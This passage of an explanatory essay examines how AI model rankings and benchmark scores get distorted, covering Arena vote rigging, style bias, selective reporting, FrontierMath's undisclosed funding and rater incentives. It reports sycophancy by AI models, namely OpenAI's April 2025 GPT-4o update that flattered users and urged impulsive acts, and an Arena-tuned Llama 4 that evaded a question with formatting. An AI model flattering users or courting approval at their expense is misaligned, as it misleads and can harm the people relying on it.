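Rankings with more votes are harder to manipulate. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of false votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total. In their data, 2 per cent was enough to move models two or three places. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so the same share would be about 100,000 votes. Arena's coding and search rankings are easier targets because they have only about as many votes as the study's data.

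### Has anybody rigged Arena?

These studies show that rigging is possible, but none found that anyone had done it. In January 2025, Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. An anonymous forum user claims to have rigged votes with a script, but the claim is unverified. Arena's statement can't rule out later rigging, and a careful attempt might leave little trace.

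Arena has also become harder to rig. Huang and colleagues estimated that if Arena had no defences, an attack would cost about $440, mostly for training software to recognise the chosen model. Arena already had some defences, such as bot detection and limits on how often people could vote, and the researchers helped it plan others, including logins. They concluded that such measures make an attack much more expensive but can't stop someone with enough money to hire many real people.

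Bettors now also have a reason to try to rig the votes, because they can bet on which model or company will lead Arena's text ranking at the end of each month. The monthly trading figures in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) add up to about $202 million on the prediction market Polymarket and $12 million on Kalshi from August 2025 to October 2026. DeFi Rate covers betting and carries promotions for these markets, but it took the figures from the markets' own data. *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025) put trading across all AI prediction markets at around $20 million in August 2025, which is compatible with DeFi Rate's $7.8 million for the Arena bets alone.

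The amount anyone could win is much smaller than these totals, because trading volume counts a contract again each time it changes hands. Volume on Polymarket has also fallen, from $36 million in December 2025 to $4 million in October 2026. Still, a gambler needs a model to be first only when the market checks the ranking, whether or not the model is any good. Campbell expected pressure from people with a stake in the programme under review, but these gamblers have a stake only in the model's ranking.

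They could succeed more easily when the gap between the leading company and its nearest rival is small. On 24 November 2026 Google held the first three places, with scores of 1,539, 1,528 and 1,523, so any rival company needed to gain at least 16 points to draw level. An attempt would be more tempting in a month when two companies were almost level.

### Honest votes on chosen questions

A person who always votes for the better answer can still move the ranking by asking only the kinds of question that suit one model. Fleisig and colleagues simulated such users. Extra questions in Hungarian lifted Reka Core from 33rd place to 18th, and extra questions in Croatian lifted a small Llama model from 38th to 23rd. Some models moved after only 500 extra questions. Choosing questions by type, such as creative or mathematical ones, worked almost as well as choosing them by language.

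No individual vote would look wrong, because none would be wrong. The same shift would happen innocently if Arena became popular in Hungary.

### Length, layout and flattery

A developer can win votes without recruiting voters by finding out what the existing ones like. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, complains that Arena's voters reward long answers, bold headings, bullet points and emojis even when the content is wrong. For example, when Surge AI asked for the time, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for Arena avoided the question and replied with a formatted list of options.

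Surge AI also checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. Random voting would produce a similar rate, but it would also give all the models nearly the same score, and their scores differ. Many battles are between answers of almost equal quality, on which careful readers would disagree too. Surge AI also has a commercial reason to make unpaid voters look unreliable. Its check is therefore better evidence of a difference between what voters and professional reviewers want than of mistakes in half the votes.

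Arena's own correction for style, from August 2024, added a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10<sup>(b − a − s)/400</sup>)

The new term, s, is the advantage, in points, that A's answer gets from its style in that battle. Arena calculated s from how the two answers differed in length and in their use of headings, lists and bold text. The software estimates the models' scores and the voters' taste for each feature at the same time. It can separate the two effects because each model's answers vary in style. If a model wins more often when its answer is the longer one, the formula attributes some of those wins to length.

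Suppose two models are equally good, but one always writes longer answers, and voters choose the longer answer 56 per cent of the time. The ordinary formula would put the wordier model 42 points ahead. The corrected formula would use other battles to estimate that length is worth 42 points, and would give the two models the same score. In Arena's analysis, length mattered far more than any kind of formatting.

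The correction can also remove deserved credit, because a longer answer may win by explaining more. A corrected ranking is therefore best used as a check on the ordinary one. If a model falls a long way after the correction, as GPT-4o-mini did, its original rank probably owed much to style.

Correcting for style doesn't stop rigging either. When Min and colleagues repeated their attack on a ranking adjusted for length, models still rose by about four places on average. Vicuna-7B gained as many as 13 places, compared with nine on the ordinary ranking. Gamblers ignore the correction because both betting markets settle on the uncorrected ranking.

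Flattery is harder to correct for than length or formatting because software has to interpret tone rather than count words and headings, and the original correction left it out. The best evidence that people reward flattery comes from outside Arena. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, analysed thousands of comparisons in which paid raters for Anthropic chose between answers. It found that agreement with the user's own views was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater would prefer. The size of the effect may be different among Arena's volunteers.

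### Does one ranking make models alike?

If every developer courts the same voters, users might end up with a choice between near-identical models. Raman, Fang and Chen, in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, used a mathematical game to work out when this would happen. Each developer divides its spending among several skills, such as coding and creative writing, and receives

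payoff = average win rate against rivals − cost of the spending

The win rate is a weighted average across the skills, with the same weights for every developer. Developers may differ in how well they turn spending into each skill.

If all developers are equally good at everything, the game has a stable outcome in which they all build the same model, but developers with different strengths may specialise. In one example, two companies compete on two equally weighted skills, and each is four times as productive as its rival in one of them. In the stable outcome, each company spends its whole budget on its stronger skill. The gains from this spending diminish, but even at the full budget, spending slightly more on the stronger skill would raise the company's win rate twice as much as spending the same amount on the weaker one.

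Companies with different strengths can still build similar models. In another example, one skill carries 65 per cent of the weight, and two companies with very different abilities both put almost all their effort into it. Whoever sets the weights can therefore influence what developers build. In a ranking based on votes, the mix of questions users ask influences developers in much the same way.

Raman and colleagues then used Arena's scores for 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026 to compare each developer's best model across eight categories, after subtracting the developer's overall strength and the average for each category. They found little sign that developers shared a common profile. Google's and Meta's models were relatively strong in creative writing and long conversations and relatively weak in coding and mathematics, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's fell into a different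 group. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 were either above expectation in every quarter or below it in every quarter.

Overall scores converged between July 2024 and September 2026. The gap between the first- and tenth-ranked models shrank by 53 per cent, and the gap between the first and fiftieth shrank by 66 per cent. Developers also improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. For every extra 10 points a developer trailed the leader in a category, its next model typically gained 4.8 extra points there.

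Raman and colleagues don't claim that the ranking caused any of this, because they can't compare these results with a world without Arena. Developers would probably have tried to fix their models' weakest subjects anyway. The method could also miss a change in style that all companies shared. If they all adopted the same cheerful, heavily formatted style, their models might gain equally in all eight categories, and the researchers' adjustment would remove the change. The study is fairly good evidence that models still differ in what they are good at, but it provides little evidence on whether they increasingly sound the same.

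Votes also become easier to exploit as models' scores converge, because a few false votes or a more appealing layout can then move a model past more rivals. Fleisig and colleagues found that strategic voting most easily moved models just below a cluster with slightly higher scores.

### The GPT-4o update

The clearest case of a company relying too much on users' approval happened outside Arena. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

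*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what went wrong. OpenAI trains its models by rewarding answers that do well on several signals, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users' feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the new signal had weakened the main one, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also included other changes, some involving memory and newer data. Each change had looked helpful alone, but the company suspected that the combination had caused the sycophancy.

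Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and in a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like it better than the old version. Some expert testers, who try out each model by talking to it, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style but didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the favourable numbers over the testers' unease, and later described this as the wrong call.

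Nobody rigged this trial. The users' approval was probably sincere, and the trial may have measured it correctly. But OpenAI used approval both to train the model and to judge the result, so the trial was poorly suited to revealing that the model had learned to seek approval at the user's expense. That fits Campbell's idea of a distorted process better than his idea of a corrupted number. The account comes from OpenAI itself, though the company had little to gain by admitting that it had overruled its own testers. It gives no figures for the trial, so we can't tell how strongly users preferred the update.

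OpenAI said it would start treating behaviour problems, such as sycophancy and deception, as reasons to block a release, even when user trials had good results. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and to let some users volunteer to try new versions early and comment on them.

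## Reporting only the favourable results

A developer can measure every score honestly and still mislead people by choosing which scores to publish after seeing them. This is called selective reporting, and it takes almost no effort. Developers have plenty of scores to choose from because, as the review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) notes, they may run benchmarks regularly while building a model.

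### Choices that remain after training

Once a model is finished, its developer still has to choose which benchmarks to show, how to word the prompts, and how many attempts and how much computing to allow for each question. It also decides which runs to count, which rival models to include and how to draw the chart.

Some of these choices hardly matter. Epoch AI tried different prompts and settings on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and one model's average scores ranged from 74 to 80 per cent. Repeating the test with the same settings produced about as much variation. The scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands, matters far more. Switching scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified changed scores by up to 11 per cent for GPT-5 and up to 15 per cent for Kimi K2 Thinking.

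A developer can also leave out some of a benchmark's tasks. Because of technical problems, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini. A model that solved 70 per cent of those 477 would have scored between 67 and 71 per cent on the full set, depending on how it did on the other 23.

Extra attempts raise a score if the developer counts a problem as solved whenever any attempt succeeds. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a report on the hardest part of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, found that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. A developer could correctly report 13 per cent for a single run or 17 per cent for the two combined.

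Even with every setting fixed, scores can vary widely between runs. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes 23 runs of one agent on the same 95 tasks, with scores from 57.9 to 76.8 per cent and an average of 69.4. Part of the variation came from the agent and part from the AI judge, which wrote new marking criteria each time. If the scores follow a bell curve, a developer that ran the test five times and published the best result would typically report about 76 per cent.

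A chart can also exaggerate the difference between the reported scores. If two models score 72 and 74 and the vertical axis starts at 70, the second bar is twice as tall as the first. Dataconomy (2025) reported that xAI was accused of publishing misleading charts for its Grok 3 model.

### Twenty tests between two equal models

Suppose two equally good models take 20 noisy tests, and each has an even chance of winning each test. One developer looks at the results and publishes five tests that its model won. This is possible whenever the model has won at least five, and the chance of that is

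1 − (1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845) ÷ 2<sup>20</sup> = 99.4%

Suppose two models are equally likely to win each of 20 independent tests, and one developer publishes only five tests that its model won. Readers see a table in which that model wins everything. If the developer had named the five tests in advance, the chance of winning them all would have been only 3 per cent. In about 99 per cent of cases, the rival could also publish five wins of its own from the same 20 tests.

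The table below gives the chance that a developer can find a given number of tests that its model wins. The last column is for a weaker model that has a 30 per cent chance of winning each test.

| Tests published | Equal model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 76% |
| 8 | 87% | 23% |
| 10 | 59% | 5% |
| 12 | 25% | Under 1% |

A longer table of wins is harder to fake, but a model that is only equal to its rival will still probably win at least ten of 20 benchmarks, which is enough to fill a ten-row table. The published margins can also look convincing. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, the five biggest wins out of 20 will show an average lead of about 3.4 points between models of identical ability.

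Near-ties of this kind are common. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* examined 394 gaps between neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scored models on the same six benchmarks. In 391 of them, the evidence was too weak to show that the higher-ranked model was better. Models further apart in the ranking may still differ clearly.

Real models also have different strengths, so some wins would appear again if someone repeated the test. If one model is better at coding and the other at law, a table of five coding tests is accurate and reproducible but is weak evidence of which model is better overall.

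Researchers have also reported results selectively on purpose, to warn their colleagues. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a collection of datasets for testing programs that classify measurements taken over time. The researchers invented a worthless method and found 20 of the datasets on which it beat the standard one. They pointed out that an outsider can't tell whether a researcher chose a subset before or after seeing the results. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) compared two well-known methods on 66 datasets and found that selective reporting could make the worse one look better.

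### Lucky runs and weak rivals in research papers

Academic researchers had these problems before AI companies began to advertise with benchmarks. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, studied programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. They trained one algorithm ten times to make a simulated animal run, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the program's chance choices. The averages of two groups of five runs differed so much that a statistical test would have indicated two different algorithms.

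Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, so one striking split may exaggerate the usual difference. But a researcher who chooses which runs to report can exaggerate a difference in the same way. Henderson and colleagues cited published papers that had reported only the best few of several runs. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Henderson and colleagues used five seeds or fewer, as did every paper they reviewed.

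The score of an old algorithm called TRPO also depended heavily on who had written the code. With the same network design, three versions scored about 1,939, 834 and 205 on the running task. Researchers could make a new method look impressive by comparing it with the weakest version.

Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that comparisons with poorly tested older methods had misled the field of metric learning, which trains networks to recognise which images show similar things. Many papers reported that their new method was more than twice as accurate as one from 2006. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the old method's low scores to a 2016 paper that had implemented it using only a tiny fraction of the available training information. Later researchers copied these scores instead of testing the old method properly.

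Some researchers also gave their own method a better starting point. One widely cited 2017 paper used a newer network than the competing methods did. Before any metric learning, that network scored 48.7 per cent on a test using photographs of birds, while the older network scored 41.1 per cent.

Musgrave and colleagues then tested 14 methods with the same network, put equal effort into finding the best settings for each, and averaged ten training runs. On the bird photographs, the 2006 method scored highest on the most familiar measure, at 68.1 per cent. On photographs of cars, the best newer method beat it by less than 4 points, so there had been some progress, but far less than a doubling.

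None of this proves that anyone deliberately weakened a rival method, since copying a published figure is normal and carelessness would explain the mistake. But researchers had little reason to question a mistake that made their own method look better, so it survived for years. In *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (2024), Gavin Leech and colleagues catalogue dozens of practices that can distort results without amounting to fraud.

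### What companies highlighted in 2025

Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, examined the announcements of 139 models that 11 leading developers released in 2025. The announcements mentioned 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63 per cent) appeared in only one developer's announcements, and 89 (39 per cent) appeared in the announcement of only one model. Even the most popular benchmark, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

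Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench consists of coding problems, but only 54 per cent of the announcements that used it presented it as a test of coding. Some called it a test of reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". In 36 cases, a developer tested its model on a benchmark it had wholly or partly created. OpenAI highlighted ten of its own benchmarks.

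Baack and colleagues conclude that highlighted benchmarks work mainly as "flexible narrative devices" for telling a story of progress. Their counts establish that customers can't use announcements to compare most models on most tests, but are weaker evidence about the companies' motives, because the researchers couldn't see which results had been left out. Their definition of a model includes image, audio and video generators, which need different tests from a coding model. They also excluded the longer technical documents that companies publish with many models, where some of the missing scores may appear.

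Developers can have good reasons to drop a benchmark. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 were released without scores on MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Several leading models had already passed 90 per cent on MMLU, so it no longer distinguished between them. But Indian developers' models had their strongest results on these two tests, and without the missing scores readers could not compare those results with the newest leading models. The assessment adds that a company may omit a score to save money or for strategic reasons.

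Companies seem to keep citing benchmarks even when there are doubts about their quality. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence contradicted the answers to about 29 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. More than 60 per cent of the mentions of the test that Baack and colleagues counted came after that report.

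To show that developers hid bad results, someone would need a list of every test they ran. The nearest substitute is Ho and colleagues' comparison of publicised and ignored benchmarks, which found only a small gap that could have been due to chance.

Readers often can't judge the published results either, because they don't know how the tests work. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) scored 12 papers that present tests of AI agents on how fully they described their methods. The average was 0.38 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for older kinds of benchmark. None gave the cost of running its test or fully specified the software around the model. The study was a small pilot, and its creators weren't certain their scoring scheme was the right one.

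### FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, with problems written by more than 60 mathematicians. It kept the problems private so that developers couldn't train models on them, and many people assumed that no AI company had access. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved 25.2 per cent of the problems, while no earlier model had solved more than 2 per cent. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's support for the benchmark became public the same day, in a footnote to a new version of Epoch AI's paper.

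The footnote didn't mention money, ownership or access, which Epoch AI explained a month later, after a complaint on the forum LessWrong. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and their solutions, except for a hold-out set of 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. OpenAI would get only the questions for that set. Epoch AI could test any company's model, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI could therefore measure its progress on FrontierMath whenever it liked, while its rivals could not.

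In the discussion under the complaint *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologised for the secrecy and said that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. Epoch AI had asked for permission to disclose the funding before the November announcement, but received it only shortly before o3 launched.

OpenAI denied having used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. This goes further than its verbal promise not to train on the problems, which would still have allowed it to test each new version of a model on the benchmark and keep the changes that raised the score.

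Nobody outside OpenAI could check the 25 per cent score at the time. Besiroglu had mentioned a hold-out set that would allow independent checks, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said it was still in development. He believed the score was genuine but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it yet. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal" and advised readers to scrutinise OpenAI's next releases.

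OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, and it scored about 10 per cent when Epoch AI ran its own test. BusinessGhana reported that OpenAI's higher figure probably came from a version with more computing power than the public one. OpenAI had partly disclosed this in December, when its research chief, Mark Chen, said that the result used "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning a lot of computing for each question. The company's published results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. Candid.Technology reported that, after the release, OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the company had optimised the public model for cost and everyday usefulness.

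Epoch AI suggests in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a page of notes on its methods, that OpenAI may have got a higher score by using a better scaffold, more computing or a different set of problems. OpenAI's test had 180 problems and Epoch AI's had 290. If the larger set included the smaller one, the choice of problems can't explain the whole gap, because OpenAI's 25.2 per cent is about 45 problems, which is still more than 15 per cent of 290. The rest would have to come from the model, the scaffold, the computing or chance.

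Later results on the hold-out problems give little sign that OpenAI's access inflated its scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 per cent of the ordinary problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of those whose solutions it lacked. On the hardest problems, it solved 25 per cent of those whose solutions OpenAI had and 55 per cent of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. The ordinary hold-out set has only 53 problems, so the test could easily miss a real advantage of 10 points. The results also don't show whether the much older o3 benefited from OpenAI's access.

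OpenAI's secret funding was an undisclosed interest, and it would have been wrong even if every score was accurate, because mathematicians couldn't decide whether they wanted to work for OpenAI and readers didn't know who owned the test. The 25 per cent score was obtained under flattering conditions, since customers couldn't get the same result from the model available to them, much as with the experimental version of Llama 4. Hiding results would be a third problem, but there is no evidence that OpenAI withheld a bad FrontierMath score. Disclosing the contract would have dealt with the secret funding, but only a test under common conditions could reveal the gap between 25 and 10 per cent.

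### Is a release table just an advertisement?

A company could reply that a release table is an advertisement, and that nobody expects a car maker to list the rival cars that are faster. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that the table is one-sided, as long as the figures are accurate and customers can check them elsewhere. Independent evaluators such as Epoch AI now make such checks possible by re-running many of the tests.

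Epoch AI found that developers' scores on GPQA Diamond matched independent ones, but other comparisons showed gaps. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites one of Google's early Gemini models, which scored lower on MMLU when outsiders tested it. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a larger gap for o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, than for o3 itself.

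| Model and benchmark | Developer's score | Independent score |
|---|---|---|
| Several models, GPQA Diamond | Matches | Matches |
| Gemini, MMLU | 71.8% | 65.2% |
| o3, FrontierMath | 25.2% | About 10% |
| o3-mini, FrontierMath | 32% | 11% |

The largest gaps are on FrontierMath, where a model can use tools and long calculations, so the developer has more ways to raise the model's score. The table probably makes developers' scores look less reliable than they usually are, because the comparisons weren't chosen at random and large gaps attract more attention than close matches.

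Independent scores aren't always more accurate than the developer's own. Epoch AI found that some companies that host other developers' models returned errors or cut answers short, which lowered the scores. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that its model's score on one test of AI agents differed by 23 percentage points depending on which interface the tester used to reach it. An outside tester may also lack the developer's knowledge of how to get the best from the model. Scores also change over time. When Cummins-Mburu and colleagues ran the same tests every day for two weeks in August 2026, the top three models often swapped places.

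Cost limits how much outsiders can check. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues cite one project that spent $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks once, and a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 that cost $26,000. Outsiders also can't re-run a benchmark that a developer has built and kept private. The advertising defence is therefore weaker for a company's own tests than for well-known public ones.

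It doesn't excuse selective reporting in a research paper, which readers take as evidence, or in a safety report. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers' reporting of chemical and biological tests varied considerably. It also doesn't excuse secret funding, because a test by an outside organisation is worth more than an advertisement only if readers know who paid for it. In this case, Epoch AI still published a score for o3 that was less than half the score its sponsor had reported.

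## Raters working to speed and agreement targets

Companies also use raters' judgements to help train models and compare versions of them. Unlike Arena's unpaid voters, raters usually work to targets, such as a number of minutes per task or a rate of agreement with colleagues. These targets can distort the ratings before anyone publishes a score.

### How rating work is organised

In a typical task, a rater reads a user's question and two answers and chooses the better one. Raters also check facts, label the tone of messages and rewrite poor answers. Large AI companies often hire raters through contractors, and some raters find tasks on marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific.

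Some clients pay by the item. *CRACKS* (2024) describes a project that paid workers 12 cents for each image in which they marked underground faults. The project raised the rate for later images to keep workers from leaving, and paid an extra $1 for each batch in which a worker's labels were consistent enough. Other clients pay by the hour. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from AITraining.jobs, counted 3,988 open roles that advertised an hourly rate on 4 December 2026. An hourly worker may still have a target time for each task.

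Clients and contractors may check quality by hiding questions with known answers among the ordinary ones, or by measuring how often a rater agrees with other raters. Marketplaces also keep an approval score, the share of a worker's past tasks that clients accepted. The study in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), for instance, was open only to Prolific workers who had completed at least 500 tasks with 98 per cent approval.

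### Why rushing pays

Suppose a job pays $0.20 an item. A rater who spends two careful minutes on each item completes 30 an hour and earns $6. One who spends 40 seconds completes 90 and earns $18. In general,

hourly earnings = 3,600 × fee per item × share of items accepted ÷ seconds per item

If the client refused to pay for half of the rushed items, the faster rater would still earn $9. Rushing earns the rater less only when the client rejects more than two-thirds of the rushed work, or when a rejection costs the rater more than the fee. Unpaid time spent finding work adds to the pressure. In a survey reported by TIME, 250 workers on five platforms that AI companies use spent 26.8 per cent of their working time on unpaid activities, such as searching for tasks and taking tests.

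A fair time limit is hard to set because careful people work at very different speeds. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) timed seven people as they compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories on six qualities. The overall median was 5.2 minutes a pair, but individual medians ranged from 1.8 to 7.0 minutes. The fastest was a professional reader who kept a steady pace. A three-minute limit would have given this reader enough time but forced most of the others to skim.

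*The Effect of Class Imbalance and Order on Crowdsourced Relevance Judgments* (2016) found that a minimum completion time helped screen out raters who answered at random, but completion time alone was not a good enough sign of quality.

Time limits can improve raters' judgements or make them worse. *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) cites earlier research in which a limit improved people's judgements of search results, perhaps because it kept them attentive. However, the review *Counting on Consensus* (2026) reports that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements. The effect probably depends largely on whether the limit only discourages dawdling or leaves raters too little time for the task.

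### Agreement targets reward guessing

If a rater's pay or job depends on agreeing with colleagues, the best strategy is to predict their ratings. Suppose a rater thinks the shorter of two answers is better but expects 70 per cent of colleagues to choose the longer one. Dishonestly choosing the longer one would raise the rater's expected chance of matching a colleague from 30 to 70 per cent. If every rater reasons this way, they may all choose the longer answer even if most of them prefer the shorter one.

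Researchers usually measure agreement with a score called kappa, which allows for the matches that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa corrects for agreement by chance. Two raters who choose between two answers by tossing coins will agree half the time, which gives a kappa of 0. With the same rate of chance agreement, raters who agree 80 per cent of the time have a kappa of 0.6. But kappa doesn't correct for shared shortcuts, so if both raters always pick the longer answer, kappa is 1, although neither has considered which answer is better. *Counting on Consensus* says that agreement shows consistency, not correctness, and warns that deadlines can inflate agreement for the wrong reasons.

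Honest raters are also inconsistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat 75 comparisons of AI answers after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer only 68 per cent of the time. A rater who picks one answer 80 per cent of the time would repeat their choice about that often, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Even if the official answer always matched this rater's usual preference, they would choose it only 80 per cent of the time. On questions like these, a rater can meet a much higher target only by learning what the checkers want. Ten people is a small sample, however, and raters should be more consistent on questions of fact than on questions of taste.

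### Hidden checks and approval scores

Hidden check questions are harder to game, because a rater who can't spot them has to take care over every item. Suppose a rater must answer at least nine of ten hidden questions correctly to keep the job. A rater who is right 95 per cent of the time will pass 91 per cent of the tests, while one who rushes and is right 80 per cent of the time will pass 38 per cent. The check loses much of its value if the hidden questions are unusually easy or are repeated, because raters can then recognise them and take care only over those.

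Good raters also sometimes miss a very strict target. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) reports that GlobalLogic, a contractor that supplies raters to Google, expected content moderators to be 97 per cent accurate. If GlobalLogic judged this on 100 items at a time, a rater whose true accuracy was 97 per cent would miss the target about a third of the time by chance.

Approval scores make a rejection hurt a worker much more than the lost fee alone would. A worker with 490 acceptances out of 500 has 98 per cent approval. After one more rejection, the worker needs 49 acceptances in a row to get back to 98. This discourages careless work, but it also gives workers a reason to avoid difficult or ambiguous tasks, much as the staff in Blau's employment office favoured the applicants who were easiest to place.

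In an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk that varied the quality required for acceptance, workers did not adjust the quality of their work in response. A strict approval rule may therefore improve ratings mainly by keeping careless workers out.

### Tired without a target

Bad ratings have at least three causes. Raters get tired even without a target, a target can tire them by making them work too fast or too long, and a target can tempt them to take deliberate shortcuts. Only the last two fit Campbell's law, because they result from the target.

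The best evidence on the first cause comes from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In *The Crowd is Made of People*, Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2022) analysed several hundred thousand scores that trained judges gave to web pages. Microsoft audited these judges and paid them by the hour, so they had little reason to hurry. Yet they spent 0.16 seconds less on each successive page. Their scores also rose by about 1.09 points on a 100-point scale for each hour of a session, and consecutive scores became more alike.

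Practice could explain why the judges sped up, but not why their scores bunched at the favourable end. Thomas and colleagues concluded that tired judges found it easier to assume a page was adequate than to check it. The drift is small for any one page, but it matters because new versions of Bing usually differ from old ones by a few points at most. If judges saw one version's pages at the start of a session and the other's three hours later, the second version could score higher just because the judges were tired.

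Unpleasant material wears people out sooner. A worker interviewed for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) could "just keep going" with other tasks but had to leave the computer every half hour or so when labelling hate speech.

A newer study found a much larger decline, but its cause is less clear. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five possible labels, this means two students typically agreed on about 94 per cent of tweets at the start and 68 per cent at the end.

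Speed doesn't explain the fall in agreement. The students' median time per tweet dropped from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but they sped up most early on, while agreement was still high. There is only weak evidence for the researchers' suspicion that two students had drifted into "autopilot". The researchers suspected this because the two gave the same label several times in a row more often as the work went on. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 tweets to between 1.7 and 1.9. But about 85 per cent of the final labels were negative or neutral, so a careful person labelling the tweets in random order would have produced runs of about 1.6.

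Timing was the best predictor of agreement. When all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute, kappa was 0.98, and when their labels were more than a day apart, it was 0.65. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that university deadlines led the students to spread the later work over more days. Another possibility is that students who worked at the same time compared answers, which would produce near-perfect agreement. They were supposed to work independently, and there is no evidence that they didn't.

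Raters' work doesn't always get worse over time. In records of nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, workers who repeated the same tasks for weeks or months produced work of extremely stable quality. But the records don't show how the workers who left would have done if they had stayed, and tasks that suit a marketplace may be less tiring than reading long chatbot answers.

### Raters who hand the work to AI

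The most obvious shortcut for a rater is to let a language model do the task. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) compared the costs of finding errors in computer-written text. Crowd workers cost about $500 per 1,000 texts and averaged 129 seconds on each, while OpenAI's o3-mini cost $3.60 per 1,000. A worker paid 50 cents a text could therefore get the model's answer for less than half a cent.

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues, was an early attempt to measure how often crowd workers used language models to do their tasks. The researchers paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts of medical papers, recorded their keystrokes and trained a program to recognise machine-written summaries. They estimated that workers had used language models for 33 to 46 per cent of the summaries.

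A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated that around 30 per cent of workers used a language model to summarise text when they had no instructions about AI. Asking them not to use one, and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half. The summaries written with a model's help were good but resembled one another.

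These estimates are three years old and concern writing rather than rating. Raters may have less to gain from using a chatbot, because choosing between two answers is quicker than writing a summary. But they are harder to catch, because a rater can see which answer a chatbot prefers on another screen and click the matching button without pasting anything. This would also raise raters' agreement scores, since two raters who consult the same model will usually agree.

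Raters save time with a language model when they accept its answer instead of judging for themselves. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators who saw a model's suggestions but still had to decide for themselves were no faster than those who worked alone. They also had to rate each suggestion, which may have used up any time they saved.

### The people who rate Google's AI

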